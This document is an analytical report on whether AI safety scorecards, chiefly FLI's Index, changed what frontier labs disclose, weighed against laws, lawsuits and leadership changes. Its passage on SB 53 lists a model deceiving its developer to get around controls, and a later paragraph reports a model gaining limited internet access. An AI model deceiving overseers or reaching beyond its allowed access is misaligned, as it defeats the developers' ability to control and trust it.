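Graders can fairly claim credit for a change if they asked for it, the lab then made it, the timing fits and no other cause explains it better. Answering FLI's survey easily meets this test, because nobody else was asking labs to fill it in. Other causes are much harder to rule out for the documents that labs publish themselves, because new laws, lawsuits, embarrassing incidents, leadership changes and other campaigns all put pressure on labs in the same two years.

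### What FLI asked for and what labs did

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave each company advice it could follow "with relatively modest effort", and FLI has advised companies in a similar way in both editions since. The table lists the main disclosure requests that FLI made to more than one lab and that outsiders can check.

| Edition | Request | Labs FLI asked | Labs that had done it by 3 June 2026 |
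|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic, in part |
| July 2025 | Publish test results in model cards | DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Z.ai | Meta and xAI, in part |
| July 2025 | Publish a safety framework | DeepSeek, Z.ai | None |
| December 2025 | Publish a whistleblowing policy | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None |
| December 2025 | Publish a safety framework | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None |
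| December 2025 | Publish system cards, or fuller ones | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Meta, in part |
| December 2025 | Sign the EU code, or consider it | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai | None |
| December 2025 | Complete the survey | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Meta |

That makes 26 requests to individual labs, counting repeats. The American labs met five of their nine, four of them only in part. The Chinese labs met none of their 17, although Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' misaligned behaviour. Chinese labs answer mainly to regulators at home, so a poor grade from an American nonprofit probably puts less pressure on them.

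In December 2025, FLI also stopped asking Google DeepMind and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies, after both companies had described them in its autumn survey. Tegmark cited Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned something from the survey answers, but neither company has released the policy itself.

FLI's July 2026 recommendations to the leading labs were less about disclosure and more about action. FLI asked for measurable danger thresholds, clear authority to stop a release and a return to the labs' earlier promises to pause. One of its few new requests about sharing information was that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

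### Information Sharing grades in the last two editions

| Lab | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | -0.4 |
| OpenAI | B | B- | -0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | +0.7 |
| Meta | D- | D+ | +0.6 |
| xAI | C | D | -1.0 |
| Z.ai | C- | D | -0.7 |
| Alibaba | D+ | D | -0.3 |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- | -1.0 |
| Mistral | Not graded | D- | |

Of the eight labs graded in both editions, six scored lower in the later one and two scored higher. Their average score fell from 2.0 to 1.7, about the difference between a C and a C-.

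This is the fairest comparison between editions that the Index allows, because both used the same ten indicators for the domain. FLI had used only six in July 2025. For December it added the EU code, the Seoul commitments and the Superintelligence Statement, and moved lobbying in from the governance domain. DeepSeek's rise from an F to a C- between July and December may therefore be due more to the new indicators than to anything it published.

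The reviewers may have applied a different standard even with the same indicators. The panel had lost two members and gained one. FLI had also added summaries of American state laws to the grading sheets. It told reviewers that the summaries were only context, but a lab's disclosure can seem less generous to reviewers who know that the law requires similar disclosures.

The Chinese labs' grades suggest that the reviewers' views did shift. In December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reviewers commended several practices that Chinese law requires, including incident reporting. By July, FLI attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to Chinese regulation, not to leadership by the companies. All three Chinese labs got lower grades for Information Sharing, possibly because reviewers gave them less credit for obeying the law.

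xAI's fall is easier to connect to its conduct, since it skipped the survey and let its published system prompts go out of date. Google DeepMind's rise is something of a puzzle. It had already answered the survey in December, and it still publishes neither its system prompts nor a behaviour specification.

### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53 is the main alternative to the scorecards as an explanation for changes labs have made since late 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Anthropic, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called the bill a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

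Large developers must publish a safety framework. Before deploying a powerful new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the steps they took to follow the framework. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

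Other information goes only to the state. Developers send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- a breach of a model's weights that causes death or injury
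- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

Three of the four require actual harm, so a lab can have many worrying incidents that it need not report.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, uses the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it happened. It keeps the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Illinois's SB 315 adds the yearly outside audit from 2028.

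Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice write a report on each of their most advanced models for the EU's AI Office. Each report describes how the company intends the model to behave and includes the system prompt. The public may get a summarised version, without details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

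The code therefore helps regulators more than it helps graders. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the code, which calls for them to show the AI Office their system prompts, but FLI found that neither company publishes them.

The laws may deserve only part of the credit. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. For those companies, the law mainly makes these practices harder to drop.

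The scorecards grade labs on publishing safety research, but none of these laws requires it, which helps to separate the effects of the scorecards from those of the laws. FLI's list shows almost the same number of papers in 2025 as in 2024. If the Index has encouraged labs to publish more research, the effect is too small to see in the yearly totals.

### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute's first Index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), came out on 11 December, so it cannot have prompted the policy. AI Lab Watch may have, because Stein-Perlman's checklist had given points for whistleblower policies since April.

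A scandal explains the policy's release much better. That summer, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to make staff ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such disclosures and released its policy a few months later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the strongest case for the Index's influence. FLI asked for it in July 2025. In its answers to the next survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), Anthropic said that the policy was not public but that it expected to share more "in the near future". It published a policy that December. AIWI points out in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that this policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Policies on other kinds of misconduct were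 still private at the time, so FLI did not get the full policy it had asked for.

SB 53 was about to take effect when Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic released its plan for complying with the law on 19 December, the day after AIWI's article. The law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This could explain why Anthropic was working on its policy, but not why it published the policy, which SB 53 does not require. The EU code, which Anthropic had signed, comes closer to explaining publication, since it mentions putting the policy on a company's website as one example of a healthy risk culture.

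The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) was also running a campaign called Publish Your Policies. It began in July 2025, soon after that month's Index, and gathered more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. The launch post, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the Index as support, and AIWI later helped FLI with its research on the quality of labs' policies. Nobody can separate the Index's effect from the campaign's, but together they probably had some influence, since both asked for the step the law left optional.

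The pressure seems to have worked only on a lab that was already fairly willing. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same request from FLI and faced much the same legal pressure, but none has published a full policy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when Transformer asked whether it would publish one. One company, which AIWI did not name, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter.

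OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy in January 2026. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* described the update as following similar steps by Anthropic and suggested that other companies might feel pressure to do the same. If that is right, a scorecard that leads one lab to change can indirectly affect its competitors. But OpenAI's update also came within two weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

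Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for Governance and Accountability rose from a B- to a B, while OpenAI's fell from a C+ to a C. Reviewers also considered how each company treats dissenters and criticised OpenAI for dismissing Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination.

### Frameworks, risk reports and system prompts

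Meta changed its published commitments more than any other low-graded lab. In the second version of its safety framework, released in 2026, Meta promises a behaviour specification, followed by results showing how well its models keep to it. It will put those results in "preparedness reports" on its models. It also plans to give authorities, "as appropriate", summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

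FLI may have influenced what Meta published, since it had asked Meta in December 2025 for more substantive model cards and better information sharing. But SB 53 had also just made safety frameworks and reports on new models mandatory. FLI itself connects the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other labs to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

Meta also had new leaders. Alexandr Wang, who took charge of its AI work in 2025, had co-written a paper warning that superintelligence could help people build bioweapons. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of such dangers, left that November. FLI's reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude after the reshuffle. The law and the new leadership are enough to explain the framework, and the Index may have had little to do with it.

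xAI replaced its draft safety framework in August 2025, a month after FLI had advised it to match the efforts of Anthropic and OpenAI. That looks like a quick response, but xAI had promised to update the draft months earlier and missed its own deadline. The company may simply have been late.

Anthropic's regular risk reports more closely match a grader's request. In July 2025 FLI asked Anthropic to explain how each test related to a particular risk, and Stein-Perlman had made a similar criticism on AI Safety Claims. Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It may redact parts for legal or security reasons, and outside experts review the reports publicly under certain conditions, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

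Anthropic had already tried the idea in its pilot sabotage report of October 2025. The report came after FLI's request but before SB 53 took effect, so the law is a weaker explanation here than for Meta. But California's governor had signed the law in September, and Anthropic's own researchers had reasons to want such reports. The graders may have helped prompt the report, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

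xAI's release of its system prompts had nothing obvious to do with a scorecard. The company acted after the two unauthorised changes to Grok's prompts in 2025, and promised to keep the published versions up to date. FLI gave it credit for this in the following editions, but the prompts then went out of date. The collection listed prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, while the model FLI was grading was Grok 4.1. Credit from the Index was evidently not enough to make xAI maintain something it had started under pressure.

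A change that soon follows a watchdog's recommendation may have another cause. On 2 December 2025 FLI recommended that OpenAI do more to prevent suicide and psychosis among its users. Sixteen days later OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec with a section of principles for users under 18. The section probably took longer than that to write, and a far more likely cause is the lawsuit OpenAI had faced since August over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine.

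In November 2026 OpenAI announced it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes are close to FLI's advice that July to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. But OpenAI had since dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, and had paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. Those events gave it stronger reasons to act than FLI's advice did. The safety cases would also tell outsiders more about the models only if OpenAI published them.

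### Reversals and labs that did nothing

Labs have also moved away from what graders wanted. In July 2025 FLI praised Anthropic as the only company to run human trials of whether its models help people with biological weapons. In December it listed Anthropic's lack of a new trial as a deterioration. In July 2026 it found that no company had run such a trial on the model FLI was grading. Anthropic was a likely lab to respond to FLI's criticism, which suggests that the criticism doesn't have much influence over expensive tests.

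Mistral and Z.ai promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework and still have not. The Index has probably added little pressure on Mistral, which FLI first graded in July 2026. FLI has given Z.ai the same advice in three editions. Z.ai is not ignoring FLI, since it answers FLI's survey and its chief executive signed the Superintelligence Statement.

The four labs that weakened their promises to pause did so despite years of attention from graders. Pausing could put a lab behind its competitors, and the labs apparently considered that worse than a lower grade.

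### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an outside measure by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, can help show whether labs became more open in general. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023.

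The lower scores don't necessarily mean that scorecards failed to make labs more open, because the researchers changed the test. They added indicators and "raise[d] the bar" on several others, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It was the first edition to change the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could therefore score lower.

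The group of companies also changed. Four of the 13 (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) were new, but they can't account for the whole fall. If the other nine had still averaged 58, the newcomers would have needed to average less than two points to bring the overall average down to 40.69. The rest of the fall must come from the harder test, less disclosure or both, and the averages do not show how much each contributed.

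The results for individual companies are more informative about motives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the table. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. AI21 Labs, a much smaller developer, went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the researchers scored considerably higher. That effort is partly a form of openness, because a company that fills in a public report discloses what is in it.

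Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models. This is weak evidence that the code influenced them, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The Stanford team concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. Anthropic and Google DeepMind responded differently to the same request about whistleblowing, which supports that conclusion.

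The index covers much more than safety, so a company could improve its score by describing its training data without revealing any risk findings. It therefore measures how much labs disclose in general rather than whether they made the specific changes FLI requested.

### How firms respond to other ratings

Researchers have studied the effects of ratings for longer in other industries. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) examined several hundred companies that an agency had rated for socially responsible investors. The agency had expanded its coverage, so they could compare newly rated firms with others. Firms that received poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the rest. The effect came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that could improve cheaply.

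The comparison with environmental ratings fits Meta fairly well. Meta had poor grades, new laws to comply with and some easy steps it could take, such as answering the survey. The comparison does not fit xAI, which was in much the same position but became less open. It is also limited because environmental ratings guided investors' decisions, and there is little sign that AI scorecards do.

Grades can also lead people to raise their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) found that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania encouraged doctors and hospitals to choose healthier patients for surgery, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. An AI lab could similarly publish only the tests it expects to pass, or make promises that require nothing of it. Labs could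 use such promises to raise their SaferAI ratings, and could answer FLI's survey selectively.

Improvements that follow the introduction of grades can have other causes, as a dispute over restaurant hygiene grades shows. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grades in their windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the illness data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that a record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and that the same apparent improvement occurred in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The effect of FLI's grades is harder to isolate, because FLI grades only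 nine labs, most of them subject to the same new laws, while the restaurant researchers could compare thousands of restaurants and whole counties.

FLI could still learn more about its influence with an experiment. It could list 40 small disclosures that labs have not made, publicly request 20 chosen at random, and count how many in each group the labs had made by the next edition. If labs made nine of the 20 that FLI requested and two of the others, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But FLI would have to wait several months before requesting the other 20.
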